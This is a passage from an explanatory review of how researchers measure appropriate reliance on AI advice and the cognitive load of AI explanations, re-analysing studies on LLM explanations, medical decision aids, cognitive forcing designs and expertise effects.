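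Calculating $d'$ for one person is awkward when there are few errors. An officer who rejects all six wrong recommendations has a false-alarm rate of 0, and $z(0)$ is minus infinity. *Interacting with fallible AI* uses a common remedy, adding half a case to every count, so that 0 of 6 becomes 0.5 of 7. Even then, accepting one wrong recommendation instead of none lowers the officer's $d'$ by about 0.67, as much as the chart's effect on the officers. The study therefore estimates everyone's $d'$ together in a statistical model that accounts for the greater uncertainty when wrong advice is rare.

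Averaging people's rates before computing $d'$, as in the table above, avoids infinite values but tends to understate sensitivity when some people accept advice more readily than others. Suppose one officer accepts 95% of right advice and 50% of wrong advice, while another accepts 50% and 5%. Each has a $d'$ of 1.64, but their average rates, 72.5% and 27.5%, give a $d'$ of 1.20. If an explanation makes people more alike in how readily they accept advice, the group's $d'$ can therefore rise even if nobody has become better at judging it.

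All these measures treat accepting wrong advice as a mistake, even when nobody could have known it was wrong. A loan officer who follows the model's advice to lend to a borrower with a spotless file has acted sensibly, even if the borrower later falls ill and defaults. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) proposes comparing people with an ideal decision-maker who has the same information. It separates losses caused by following the AI too often or too rarely from those caused by misjudging which cases to follow it in. This is fairer, but it requires the researcher to work out how much the information in each case could improve decisions.

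### False trust and hard science problems

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, May 2026) proposes another measure, false trust, which is the share of accepted answers that are wrong. Despite its name, it measures a judgement about the AI's answers, not an attitude. In the loan study, false trust is 4/18 (22%) for borrowers without the chart and 5/21 (24%) for those with it, barely below the 25% that would result from accepting every answer. For officers, it falls from 17% to 11% with the chart.

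False trust depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. If that share is $p$, then

$$\text{false trust} = \frac{pF}{pF + (1-p)H}$$

If people accept 75% of an AI's right answers and 54% of its wrong ones, their false trust (the share of accepted answers that are wrong) is 42% when half of the AI's answers are wrong, but only 7% when one in ten is. False trust therefore can't be meaningfully compared between studies in which the AI's error rates differ. $d'$ is the same in both cases because it depends only on the two acceptance rates.

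The experiment had five conditions with 25 people each, all high-school graduates recruited online. They judged whether DeepSeek R1, a language model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, had correctly solved eight problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. The problems came from a very hard entrance exam for Indian engineering colleges, so few participants could check the answers. Four of the eight answers were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents for each correct judgement.

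One group saw only the answers. Another also saw the reasoning trace, the text that the model had generated on its way to the answer, and a third saw a summary of that trace. A fourth group saw an explanation that a different model had written afterwards to argue for the answer. The last group saw arguments both for and against it. The published acceptance rates yield these values of $d'$:

| What people saw | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | False trust | $d'$ |
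|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 47.3% | 0.16 |
| Summary of the reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 43.6% | 0.39 |
| Arguments for | 74.0% | 58.0% | 43.9% | 0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 40.9% | 0.54 |
| Full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 41.9% | 0.57 |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the arguments for and against improved people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, but their figures don't support this. People who saw the full reasoning trace discriminated just as well, and both groups got 60.4% of their judgements right. People accepted more right answers and fewer wrong ones with the arguments for and against than with the answer alone, but this was also true of the summary and, by a very small margin, the full trace. They also state that reasoning traces and one-sided explanations increased false trust, yet false trust was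 highest in the group that saw no explanation.

The arguments for and against stood out because they did not make people more likely to accept an answer. People who saw them accepted 57.3% of all answers as correct, the same share as people who saw only the answer, while people who saw the full trace accepted 64.5%. If accepting a wrong answer is much worse than rejecting a right one, the arguments for and against seem like the better choice.

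Even that is tentative, because each acceptance rate comes from about 100 judgements and the main text reports no significance tests. If we treat the judgements as independent, the 95% confidence interval for the improvement over the answer alone is about −0.1 to 0.9, both for the full trace and for the arguments for and against, so we can't rule out that neither helped.

Before seeing each answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem. The share of correct judgements varied a good deal with familiarity:

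| What people saw | Said they knew the answer | Thought they could solve it with more time | Said they could not solve it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 80.0% | 47.4% | 46.7% |
| Summary of the reasoning | 79.2% | 51.8% | 57.0% |
| Arguments for | 76.9% | 61.0% | 51.2% |
| Arguments for and against | 61.5% | 64.0% | 56.7% |
| Full reasoning trace | 63.6% | 61.7% | 58.9% |

People who said they knew the answer did best with no explanation and worst with arguments for and against, perhaps because a fluent objection can lead people to abandon something they know. On the other problems, people who saw only the AI's answer did worst. Those who thought they could work out the answer did best with the arguments for and against.

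These comparisons are weaker than the main ones because participants sorted the problems themselves, so the columns contain different people and different problems. The procedure also differed, since participants who said they knew the answer had to write it down before seeing the AI's, which may have protected them from bad advice. None of the participants was an expert, so the first column shows what people do when they think they know the answer, and physicists might behave differently.

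Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer. They found the one-sided arguments helpful most often (83%) and the reasoning trace least often (56.5%), although only the trace came from the process that produced the answer. When people called a trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the answers and judged 56% correctly. When they called it unhelpful, they accepted 36% and judged 67% correctly. Participants gave this rating after judging the answer, so those who had decided it was wrong may have marked down the explanation for that reason. These differences therefore don't show that feeling helped makes people careless.

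### Answers with links, and answers with more words

Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, ran a larger experiment with easier reading. (This is a different Kim from the co-author of the review of user studies cited earlier.) They asked 308 Americans eight yes-or-no questions about obscure facts, such as whether more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil. A fictional AI answered half of them wrongly. Some of its answers came with a paragraph of supporting detail, some with three links to real web pages, some with both and some with neither. Everyone saw one right and one wrong answer of each type. The values of $d'$ again follow from the published rates:

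| What came with the answer | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.2% | 78.2% | −0.33 |
| Explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | −0.17 |
| Links | 73.4% | 68.2% | 0.15 |
| Explanation and links | 79.9% | 76.9% | 0.10 |

A negative $d'$ means that people accepted wrong answers more often than right ones. The researchers deliberately chose questions that most people in a pilot study got wrong, so the AI's wrong answers sounded more plausible than its right ones. The absolute values are therefore a poor guide to everyday use, but the differences between conditions are informative.

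The explanations made people agree more with both right and wrong answers, and the small rise in $d'$ could easily be chance. The links raised $d'$ by about 0.5, which is very unlikely to be chance. This is surprising because 189 of the 308 participants never clicked a link. When the AI was wrong, people answered correctly 37% of the time if they clicked a link and 24% if they didn't. But people chose whether to click, so some of that difference may be because more careful participants clicked more. The links also led to mostly accurate pages, which isn't always true of links from chatbots.

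An explanation can still help people spot a wrong answer if it contradicts itself, as three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers did. The one about Brazil answered yes, then gave the country's population as 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. The contradictions arose by accident on particular questions, so something else about those questions could have contributed to the difference.

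In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 participants to read a language model's answers and explanations and estimate the probability that each answer was right, instead of making a yes-or-no decision. The researchers measured discrimination with the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen right answer gets a higher estimate than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1.

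With the models' ordinary explanations, people reached an AUC of 0.59 to 0.60. The models' own internal confidence, the probability they assigned to their answers, reached 0.75 to 0.78. If confidence follows normal curves of equal width for right and wrong answers, an AUC converts into sensitivity:

$$d' = \sqrt{2}\; z(\text{AUC})$$

This puts people at roughly 0.3 to 0.4 and the models at 0.9 to 1.1. The models were old (GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 and a version of GPT-4o), but the gap still shows that information about likely errors existed and that the explanations did not convey it.

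Longer explanations made people more confident without making them better at spotting errors. The AUC was 0.54 with long explanations and 0.57 when the model wrote only a sentence like "I am not sure that the answer is [A]". Steyvers and colleagues then looked only at cases in which the wording happened to match the model's internal confidence. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones in these cases, but their own answers to multiple-choice questions did not improve, because they lacked the knowledge to find a better answer among the other three options. A loan officer who correctly doubts the model has an easier time, since there is only one other possible decision.

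### Ten clinicians and the age of a foetus

Advice about quantities is also hard to classify as right or wrong, because an estimate is rarely exactly right. Nicolson and colleagues therefore compared the model's error with that of the participant's first estimate. They counted reliance as appropriate if the participant moved towards the model's estimate when it was closer to the truth than their own, and did not when it was further away.

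The rule can misjudge small adjustments. Suppose a foetus is 28 weeks old, a sonographer first says 26, and the model says 31. The model's error (three weeks) is larger than hers (two weeks), so if she moves to 27, she has over-relied under the rule, even though her estimate has improved. Nicolson and colleagues acknowledge that they judge whether the behaviour was justified, not whether it helped.

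Ten clinicians estimated ages from 65 ultrasound images in each of three stages, at least a day apart. Their errors averaged 23.5 days in the first stage, when they worked alone, 15.7 days in the second, when they saw the model's estimates, and 14.3 days in the third, when they also saw its explanations, which matched parts of each image with similar parts of images from the model's training. The model's own errors averaged 9.4 days, so the clinicians would have done better by copying its estimates.

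None of the measures of reliance changed significantly when the explanations arrived:

| | Model's estimate | Estimate and explanation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of advice | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.58 |
| Agreement with the model | 70% | 73% | 0.77 |
| Appropriate reliance | 65.8% | 69.2% | 0.3 |
| "I trust the algorithm" (1 to 5) | 3.3 | 3.0 | 0.45 |

With only ten people, this result does not rule out sizeable effects. The researchers also compared average errors in the last two stages as if different people had taken part in each, which discards information about how each person changed. Comparing each clinician with themselves, using the individual changes listed in the paper, gives an average improvement of 1.4 days (95% confidence interval −1.7 to 4.5 days), so the explanations may have helped considerably or done slight harm. Because everyone went through the stages in the same order,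 any improvement could also come from practice.

Individual clinicians reacted very differently, which the averages don't show. One agreed with the model on 49% of the images without explanations and 98% with them, while another's agreement fell from 97% to 69%. Two agreed with it every time in both stages. Six clinicians became more accurate in the last stage and four became less accurate. One of those four wrote that the explanations had made them "lose interest in what the algorithm thought", so they stopped looking at its estimates.

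Clinicians who found the explanations helpful tended to benefit from them. Agreement with the statement "I found the explanations helpful in making my estimates" correlated with the change in error (r = −0.74, p = 0.014), where a negative change is an improvement. The confidence interval is wide, from about −0.93 to −0.21, and the researchers tested many other predictors. Still, the result suggests that people can sometimes tell whether an explanation is helping them.

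This appears to contradict *Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making* (Nagendran, Festor and colleagues, 2023), in which 86 intensive-care doctors prescribed fluid and a drug that raises blood pressure for 16 patients with sepsis. For each patient, a doctor saw either no advice, what colleagues had prescribed, an AI's suggested doses, or those doses with a chart of the most important factors. Compared with no advice, the AI's suggestion shifted the fluid dose by an average of 90 ml an hour without the chart and 85 ml an hour with it, so the chart did not add to the AI's influence. How useful the doctors said the explanations were did not correlate with how closely they followed the AI.

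However, Nicolson and colleagues related helpfulness to a change in accuracy, while Nagendran and colleagues related it to the distance between a doctor's dose and the AI's. A doctor may find a chart useful because it shows that the AI has relied on something irrelevant, and then ignore the AI's dose. Another may prescribe the AI's dose because she would have chosen it anyway, which also makes agreement rates hard to interpret. Sepsis also has no agreed correct dose, so Nagendran and colleagues could not check whether the doctors who valued the explanations prescribed better.

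The bank could test this more directly, because it knows which loans were repaid. It could show each officer the chart for a random half of the applications, ask after each of these whether the chart helped, and compare each officer's $d'$ with and without it. If the officers who call the chart helpful also show larger gains in $d'$, their ratings are informative. If those officers merely accept more advice, the ratings measure how persuasive the chart is.

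## Measuring cognitive effort

An explanation can improve decisions but require more attention than a busy loan officer can spare. Researchers therefore measure cognitive effort, usually hoping it will be low. But using an explanation takes some effort, so a very low score may mean that people ignored the explanation.

### Three kinds of load

Cognitive load theory is based on the limits of working memory, the small store in which people hold information while they think about it. *SLATE* (2026), a benchmark for AI-generated teaching slides, summarises the theory's three kinds of load. Intrinsic load comes from the complexity of the material, extraneous load from poor design, and germane load from forming schemas, the organised knowledge that lets people treat many details as a single unit.

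In the hypothetical bank's SHAP chart, the number of factors the model combines creates intrinsic load. A colour key on a separate page would add extraneous load. A borrower takes on germane load by working out that overdrafts count for more when debts are high.

Researchers disagree about whether they can measure intrinsic, extraneous and germane load separately. Some questionnaires have separate items for each, such as how complex the content was and how unclear the presentation was. But a borrower who has seen only one SHAP chart can hardly tell whether the difficulty came from the model or the chart. Germane load is the most disputed. It depends on what people do with the material, and later versions of the theory treat it as the share of working memory that people devote to intrinsic load, not as a separate amount to measure.

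An experiment can partly avoid the problem by changing one source of load at a time. The bank could show the same SHAP values in a tidy chart and a badly arranged one. If people report more effort with the badly arranged chart, the arrangement must be the cause, because the model and the applicants are the same.

### Asking people how hard they worked

The shortest common measure is a single item by the educational psychologist Fred Paas, on which people rate the mental effort they invested in a task from 1 (very, very low) to 9 (very, very high). It takes a few seconds, so the bank could use it after every application, while people still remember what they did, but it can't show why the effort was high.

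The NASA-TLX, which the US space agency NASA developed for jobs such as flying aircraft, has six subscales. People usually rate each from 0 to 100, and the performance scale runs from perfect to failure, so a high number always means more workload. In the weighted version, people also compare the subscales in pairs and choose the one that contributed more to their workload. Six subscales make 15 pairs, so the number of times a person chose each subscale becomes its weight $w_i$, and the weights add up to 15. With ratings $r_i$, the score is

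$$\text{weighted score} = \frac{1}{15}\sum_{i=1}^{6} w_i r_i$$

The unweighted version, often called the raw TLX, is the plain average of the six ratings. Suppose a loan officer and a borrower in the invented study give these answers:

| Subscale | Officer's rating | Officer's weight | Borrower's rating | Borrower's weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental demand | 80 | 5 | 25 | 1 |
| Physical demand | 10 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
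| Temporal demand (time pressure) | 40 | 2 | 60 | 4 |
| Performance | 30 | 3 | 35 | 2 |
| Effort | 70 | 4 | 25 | 3 |
| Frustration | 10 | 1 | 90 | 5 |

The officer's weighted score is (400 + 0 + 80 + 90 + 280 + 10)/15 = 57.3, and the borrower's is (25 + 0 + 240 + 70 + 75 + 450)/15 = 57.3. Their unweighted scores are also equal, at 240/6 = 40. Yet the officer thought hard and didn't mind, while the borrower hardly tried and was annoyed. Only the subscales show this difference, so the bank should report them as well as the total.

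Many researchers shorten or reword the scale. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) drops physical demand, which makes sense for work at a screen, and uses ratings from 1 to 7. Participants also rate how successful they were. A high rating on this item means less workload, so researchers have to reverse it before averaging. Scores from different versions of the scale are not comparable.

Workload scores also have no natural boundary between light and heavy. *Prompt-with-Me* (2025) tested a tool that helps programmers manage their instructions to language models. The six average ratings ranged from 15.91 for performance to 29.55 for mental demand, with an unweighted average of 21.06. The paper's table classifies scores from 10 to 29 as medium workload, but the paper concludes that the tool imposed only a light load. A comparison with the same work done without the tool would have been more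 useful than either label.

People can also report cognitive load in studies that did not plan to measure it. *Preliminary Quantitative Study on Explainability and Trust in AI Systems* states that interactive explanations occasionally increased cognitive load, but its methods section lists no measure of load. The study had 15 participants across four conditions, so this remark is at most a reason to measure load in future studies.

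### Time, second tasks and eyes

Response time is easy to record and doesn't depend on people's opinions. Someone who spent three seconds on a page of 200 words did not read it. Longer times are harder to interpret, because a person who spends a minute on a chart may be studying it, struggling with it or distracted by something else. Interruptions affect medians less than averages.

A secondary task measures how much capacity the main task leaves free. For example, the bank could have people press a key whenever they hear a tone. Suppose an officer takes 350 milliseconds when she has nothing else to do, 450 while reading the model's advice, and 600 while reading the advice with the chart. The chart seems to have cost her another 150 milliseconds of delay. The tones are themselves a burden, however, and someone who decides to concentrate on them will respond quickly but read the chart badly.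 (Thinking aloud has a similar cost, so it's best not to combine it with effort measures.)

Eye trackers record fixations, the moments when the gaze rests on one spot, and many also measure pupil size. Pupils widen when people think harder, but they also respond to light, and their normal size varies from person to person. To account for this, Borchers, Eder and colleagues (2023), in *A time slice analysis of dentistry students’ visual search strategies*, had students look at a cross for two seconds before each X-ray, then subtracted the pupil size during those two seconds from the size during the search. They also kept the lighting constant. A bank that compared a bright chart with a dark page of text would need to match their brightness, or the difference in light would also affect pupil size.

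Higher cognitive load can accompany better performance. The 107 dentistry students searched jaw X-rays for anomalies, and those who looked at an anomaly for longer at a time were more likely to identify it correctly. Borchers and colleagues had expected this late in the search, when students weigh what they have found. They had expected high load early in the search to mean that a student was overwhelmed, but longer fixations went with better diagnoses then too. On the harder X-rays, wider pupils also predicted better diagnoses. The students who did well were probably thinking about what they saw, and a researcher who treated load as purely harmful would have wrongly counted that effort against them.

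### Dermatologists and explained melanoma advice

With eye tracking, experts don't have to stop and fill in a form. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis accuracy* (Chanda, Haggenmueller and colleagues, 2025) used it with 76 dermatologists, from assistants to clinic directors. Each diagnosed 16 magnified images of skin lesions, half of them melanomas and half harmless moles. In the first phase, they saw an AI's diagnosis of each lesion. At least two weeks later, they saw the same images in the same order, with the diagnosis and an explanation. The explanation named features that dermatologists use to recognise melanoma and outlined them on the image. About two thirds took part at home with a webcam, and the others wore a dedicated eye tracker.

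Average accuracy rose from 79.9% to 82.7% (p = 0.013). The gain was about half an image per dermatologist, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.6 to 5 percentage points. Of the 76 participants, 34 improved, 20 got worse and 22 stayed the same. Everyone saw the explained version second, so some of the gain could come from having seen the images before. Chanda and colleagues consider this unlikely because studies show that radiologists remember medical images poorly. They also acknowledge that some participants may have been more careful in one phase than in the other. Giving a random half of the dermatologists the explanations first would have dealt with both problems.

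The eye data cover 753 readings in each phase, which is what 47 dermatologists would produce:

| Average fixations per image | AI's diagnosis only | Diagnosis and explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist agreed with the AI | 14.2 | 16.7 |
| Dermatologist disagreed | 19.6 | 22.7 |

Chanda and colleagues infer that disagreeing with the AI increases cognitive load, and that explanations did not reduce this load but perhaps redirected it towards understanding the AI's reasons. The first inference is plausible, but a difficult lesion could make a dermatologist both look longer and disagree more often, without the disagreement itself adding load. The second is speculative. Explanations put more on the screen, so the dermatologists would probably have made more eye fixations even if they had found the task easy. They made about five or six more fixations when they disagreed with the AI, with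 or without an explanation. Chanda and colleagues did not ask them how much effort they had made, so the fixation counts cannot be checked against the dermatologists' own ratings.

The study also shows how equipment can distort eye measures. The dedicated tracker recorded more than twice as many fixations as the webcams (19.4 against 8.2 when dermatologists agreed with the unexplained AI). For explained advice, harder images went with slightly more fixations in both groups, with a correlation of 0.13 in each. When Chanda and colleagues pooled the groups, the correlation fell to 0.01. They conclude that there was no consistent pattern, but pooling probably hid a weak relationship that was present in both groups.

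### When the eyes change and learning doesn't

A real change in where people look may not affect what they take in. *Stimulus over expertise* (Yuksel, Çapa Tayyare and Eryilmaz, 2026) describes an experiment by Sondermann, Huff and Merkt on teaching videos. When the instructor was visible, viewers spent less time looking at the content and noticed new material more slowly, but they did just as well on a knowledge test. Zhang, De Koning and Paas similarly found that labels and a moving mouse pointer changed where people looked without improving what they learned.

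In their own study, Yuksel and colleagues had 63 students of laboratory techniques or occupational therapy look for what was clinically relevant in images from both fields. Neither group looked at the critical regions of its own field's images more than the other group did. What the students looked at depended mostly on the image. The researchers also found that a processing inconsistency had inflated the raw fixation counts for one of the four combinations of student group and image type. If they hadn't caught the error, it would have looked like a very large effect.

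They point out that a long fixation can mean deep processing, but also difficulty, uncertainty or novelty. If borrowers look at the twelfth bar of the bank's chart for longer than officers do, the bank can conclude that the bar held their gaze, but it still has to ask them to find out whether they understood it.

### Easy or ignored

A low effort score is just as ambiguous, because the person may have found the chart easy or skipped it, and a clarity rating can't distinguish the two. A later test of learning can help, since people can't learn from an explanation they haven't read. *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) measured learning in a study of 221 people. One group saw an AI's explanations without its recommendations, so they had to decide for themselves, while another received only minimal feedback on their answers. The first group scored 0.34 on a measure of learning and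 the second 0.14. A replication with 270 people found the same pattern. Learning is good evidence that people processed the explanations, but a lack of learning is weaker evidence that they didn't, because experts may have already known what the explanations said.

### Making people think

If people skip explanations to save effort, a designer could make skipping harder. This is the aim of cognitive forcing, an idea from medicine, where checklists and diagnostic time-outs interrupt quick decisions.

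The best-known test with AI explanations is by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*. In the study, 199 online workers looked at pictures of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates, and chose a low-carbohydrate replacement with a similar taste. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals and explained its suggested replacements. Some designs showed this help immediately, sometimes with the AI's confidence. In the three forcing designs, participants had to click to see the help, wait 30 seconds for it, or make their own choice first. Each participant tried two of the study's designs.

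| | No AI | Help shown at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI's wrong choice of ingredient | – | 64% | 48% |
| Chose the right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Chose the right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| "I found this task difficult" (1 to 5) | 3.66 | 2.86 | 2.84 |
| "The system was complex" (1 to 5) | 3.19 | 2.64 | 2.95 |
| "I trust this AI's suggestions" (1 to 5) | – | 3.91 | 3.72 |
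| "I would like to use this system frequently" (1 to 5) | 3.13 | 3.78 | 3.62 |

The forcing designs clearly reduced over-reliance, but when the AI was wrong, people using them still did much worse than people without AI. Overall accuracy did not improve. The AI gave wrong advice on a quarter of the meals, so the averages imply that accuracy on the other meals fell from about 72% to 67%, which cancelled most of the gain.

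There is mixed evidence for the trade-off this experiment is often remembered for, in which the designs that worked best were the ones people liked least. People found the forcing designs more complex, but the differences in trust and preference were significant only among people with a high need for cognition, a personality trait that describes how much someone enjoys thinking hard. The other evidence for the trade-off is correlational. People who found the task harder did better when the AI was wrong and worse when it was right, which we would expect from people who rely less on the AI, whichever design they used.

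It is also uncertain whether the forcing designs made people think harder. Difficulty ratings were nearly identical, and the study had no other measure of effort. People who never clicked the help button could not have followed the AI's wrong suggestion, so over-reliance may have dropped partly because people saw less advice.

Buçinca and colleagues also conclude that cognitive forcing mainly helped people with a high need for cognition. That is true for the complete decision, including the replacement. When the AI was wrong, the share who got everything right rose from 2% to 11% in that group and from 3% to 6% in the rest. But the gains were similar for the choice of ingredient, from 8% to 29% in the group with a high need for cognition and from 9% to 26% in the rest.

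### Newer tests of forcing

Later results depend on the task. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment in which 373 people judged psychiatric patients' risk of violence. Three forcing designs failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations, particularly among people with a low need for cognition. In writing tasks, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) found no significant difference in NASA-TLX scores between designs (p = 0.39), but a large one between tasks (p < 0.001). A questionnaire about the whole task may miss the effort that one part of the screen requires, so the bank should ask specifically about the chart.

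Another approach is to leave out part of the explanation so that people have to complete it. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* tested this with 264 people who looked for the shortest path through a network and 210 who corrected short texts. Partial explanations reduced over-reliance. However, *AI Watchdog* describes a comparison in which partial solutions reduced reliance on wrong answers compared with no explanation, but complete solutions reduced it more.

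This is less surprising given five studies with 731 people, reported in the same paper, which found that explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI's answer took less effort than solving the problem. A complete path through a network is easy to check by adding up its lengths, while a partial path leaves more work to do. The bank's SHAP chart doesn't make the AI's answer easy to check in this way, because an officer can add up the bars without learning whether the applicant will repay. An explanation that pointed her to the bank statement with the missed payments would be easier to check.

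Reicherts, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested an AI that responds to people's own reasons for an investment decision instead of recommending one, and found that it fitted better into how they made the decision. It is still unclear whether any such design keeps working over time. In *Open Questions Towards Skill-Sustaining Reliance in Reflective AI Engagement*, de Jong (2026) notes that most evaluations last a single session. These could miss later changes in behavior. For example, a loan officer who has to wait 30 seconds for every file may use the time to think about the applicant on the first day, but do something else by the second week.

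### When detail that helps novices burdens experts

Suppose the bank adds a sentence to each bar of its chart, such as "High debts leave less money for repayments". A borrower may need this to understand the bar. A loan officer already knows it, but still has to read it to check for anything new. *Expertise Reversal Effect and Its Implications for Learner-Tailored Instruction* (Kalyuga, 2007) reviews research on this problem in teaching. The expertise reversal effect occurs when support that helps novices becomes useless or harmful for people who know more. *Rethinking pre-training* gives the usual explanation: experts have schemas that already organise the information, so detailed guidance is redundant and adds to their cognitive load.

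There is fairly strong evidence from teaching that the amount of support learners need depends on what they already know. Learning and the Brain's *One Size Doesn’t Fit All* reports a 2025 meta-analysis by Tetzlaff, Simonsmeier and colleagues of 60 studies with almost 6,000 participants. Learners with little prior knowledge did better with more support (d = 0.505), and those with a lot did better with less (d = −0.428). The results vary between studies, however. *Worked examples, cognitive aptitudes and the self‐explanation mechanism* found that worked examples helped less as prior knowledge increased, but could not establish whether they became harmful.

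One of the closest experiments from teaching is *The expertise reversal effect concerning instructional explanations* (2012), in which 93 students used a computer program about statistics with or without explanations. The expertise reversal effect appeared when students applied their knowledge to new problems, but not when they only had to remember it. The "experts" were students who had read an introduction with extra examples and illustrations, so they knew far less about statistics than a loan officer knows about lending.

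The evidence so far doesn't show a reversal with AI explanations. In the melanoma study, dermatologists' experience was practically unrelated to how much their accuracy improved with explanations (a correlation of −0.08, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly −0.3 to 0.2). An earlier study by the same group found that dermatologists who used skin microscopes more often benefited more, which is the opposite of a reversal. But both studies compared an explanation with none, whereas the theory predicts how much detail people need. The explanations also named features that dermatologists already work with.

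For several AI-generated slide decks, *SLATE* reports that learners who started with high scores did worse afterwards, and attributes this to expertise reversal. Regression to the mean could produce the same pattern, since some high scores on a first test are due to luck.

Research on other kinds of help is no more consistent. *Visual Cue Interactions in AR-Guided Needle Insertion* (2026) tested visual cues in an augmented-reality display during a simulated biopsy. As the theory predicts, a line showing the needle's path improved novices' accuracy, with no comparably clear benefit for experts. But an extra window made novices about 28% slower and experts about 12% faster. Perhaps the experts knew what to look for in the window, while the novices had one more thing to watch. Extra detail in an AI explanation could similarly help officers who can use it but burden borrowers who can't.

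*Precision Proactivity* (2025) estimated intrinsic and extraneous load separately while professionals worked with AI. Higher load of either kind was associated with lower-quality work. The link between intrinsic load and quality did not vary significantly with experience (p = 0.93), although cognitive load theory suggests that experience should make complex material less of a burden. These associations come from ordinary work, where more experienced people may also have taken on harder material.

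To test directly for a reversal, the fictional bank would need at least two levels of detail. It could randomly give half of each group a chart with three bars and the other half a chart with twenty bars and a sentence about each bar. The result would be a reversal if borrowers decided better with the long version and officers decided better with the short one. If officers found the long version more tiring but decided just as well with it, that would be useful to know but would not be a reversal.

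### Reading effort with performance and time

A sensible rule is to look at performance first, then time, then rated effort. Performance here means how much better or worse participants did than a group that saw the AI's advice without an explanation, with right and wrong advice counted separately.

| Performance with the explanation | Time spent on it | Rated effort | Most likely reading |
|---|---|---|---|
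| Better | Short | Low | Easy to use |
| Better | Long | High | Useful but costly |
| No better | Short | Low | Skipped, or nothing new in it |
| No better | Long | High | Confusing, or unhelpful for this decision |
| Worse | Short | Low | Accepted as a sign that the AI is competent |
| Worse | Long | High | Misleading or overloading |

Some researchers combine performance and effort in one number. Paas and his colleague Jeroen van Merriënboer proposed an efficiency score:

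$$E = \frac{z_P - z_E}{\sqrt{2}}$$

Here $z_P$ and $z_E$ are a person's performance and effort, measured in standard deviations from the average. An officer one standard deviation above average on both has an efficiency $E$ of 0, and so does a borrower one standard deviation below average on both. Because $E$ doesn't distinguish these two cases, the bank should publish performance and effort separately even if it also reports $E$.

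In the invented results, the SHAP chart helped the officers tell right advice from wrong, but it did not help the borrowers. Suppose the officers spent a median of 25 seconds on each chart and rated their effort 6 out of 9, while the borrowers spent 4 seconds and rated theirs 3. Since the borrowers spent so little time on the chart and got no help from it, their low rating more likely means that they skipped it than that it suits them better, as the effort ratings alone would suggest. The bank could check by giving a few borrowers a chart whose bars plainly contradict the model's recommendation and asking afterwards whether they noticed anything odd.

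## Comparing novices with experts

Published comparisons do not agree on whether AI helps novices or experts more. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine* (Jackson, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 45 studies of clinicians using an AI's advice. Nine studies found that the AI improved the performance of experts and less expert clinicians about equally. Six found that it helped the less expert more, and two that it helped the experts more. These counts are a rough guide, because a study that reported similar gains may have been too small to detect a difference. Attitudes were more consistent, with experts trusting the AI less or finding it less helpful in four of five studies. Fewer than half of the 45 studies looked at explanations.

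### Unlabelled numbers

*The Who in XAI* (Ehsan, Passi and colleagues, 2024) compared 96 students on an AI course at an American university with 83 Mechanical Turk workers who knew nothing about AI or programming. Everyone was 25 or younger, and the groups had similar levels of education.

Participants imagined being stranded on another planet and watched videos of three robots trying to fetch supplies. The robots made the same moves but commented on them differently. One gave reasons in plain language, one only announced its moves ("I will move right"), and one displayed numbers without labels. The numbers were the AI's estimates of how good each possible move was, but nobody told the participants this. Participants ranked the robots on five qualities, including intelligence and understandability, and explained each ranking in writing.

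Both groups read more into the numbers than they had grounds for. Some AI students thought the numbers would help them find faults in the robot, even though they couldn't say what the numbers meant. Some of the other participants were impressed because the numbers made no sense to them. One wrote, "Because I could not understand [its] output, I deemed it to be intelligent". So the two groups could reach the same verdict for different reasons, and the rankings alone would not have shown this.

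Ehsan and colleagues also conclude that the AI students were more inclined to over-trust numbers, but the evidence is mixed. The students ranked the robot with numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves (p = 0.011), while the other group showed no clear preference. The two groups' intelligence rankings of the numbers robot did not differ significantly (p = 0.178), but the students ranked the announcing robot lower than the other group did (p = 0.031). Since participants had to put the three robots in order, the students may have favored the numbers robot only because the announcements impressed them less. They did rank the numbers robot significantly higher than the other group did for understandability, which is less surprising because they had just studied this kind of AI.

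### A cancer-risk tool

Rago, Palfi and colleagues (2024), in *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format on User Comprehension*, studied two groups with different domain expertise, 94 members of the public and 69 medical students. An existing algorithm estimated fictional patients' risk of gastro-oesophageal cancer. Every participant saw SHAP charts explaining the estimates for two patients. For two other patients, half of the participants saw charts based on a simpler method, Occlusion-1, and half saw the same information as text. Occlusion-1 resets one fact about the patient to a healthy baseline, such as "non-smoker", and measures how much the estimated risk changes.

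Participants rated their understanding of each explanation from 0 to 10. They then chose which of four sentences correctly described its percentages, so guessing would give 25% correct answers. The percentages in this table follow from the published odds:

| | Public | Medical students |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived understanding: SHAP chart | 5.62 | 6.18 |
| Perceived understanding: Occlusion-1 chart | 5.49 | 6.81 |
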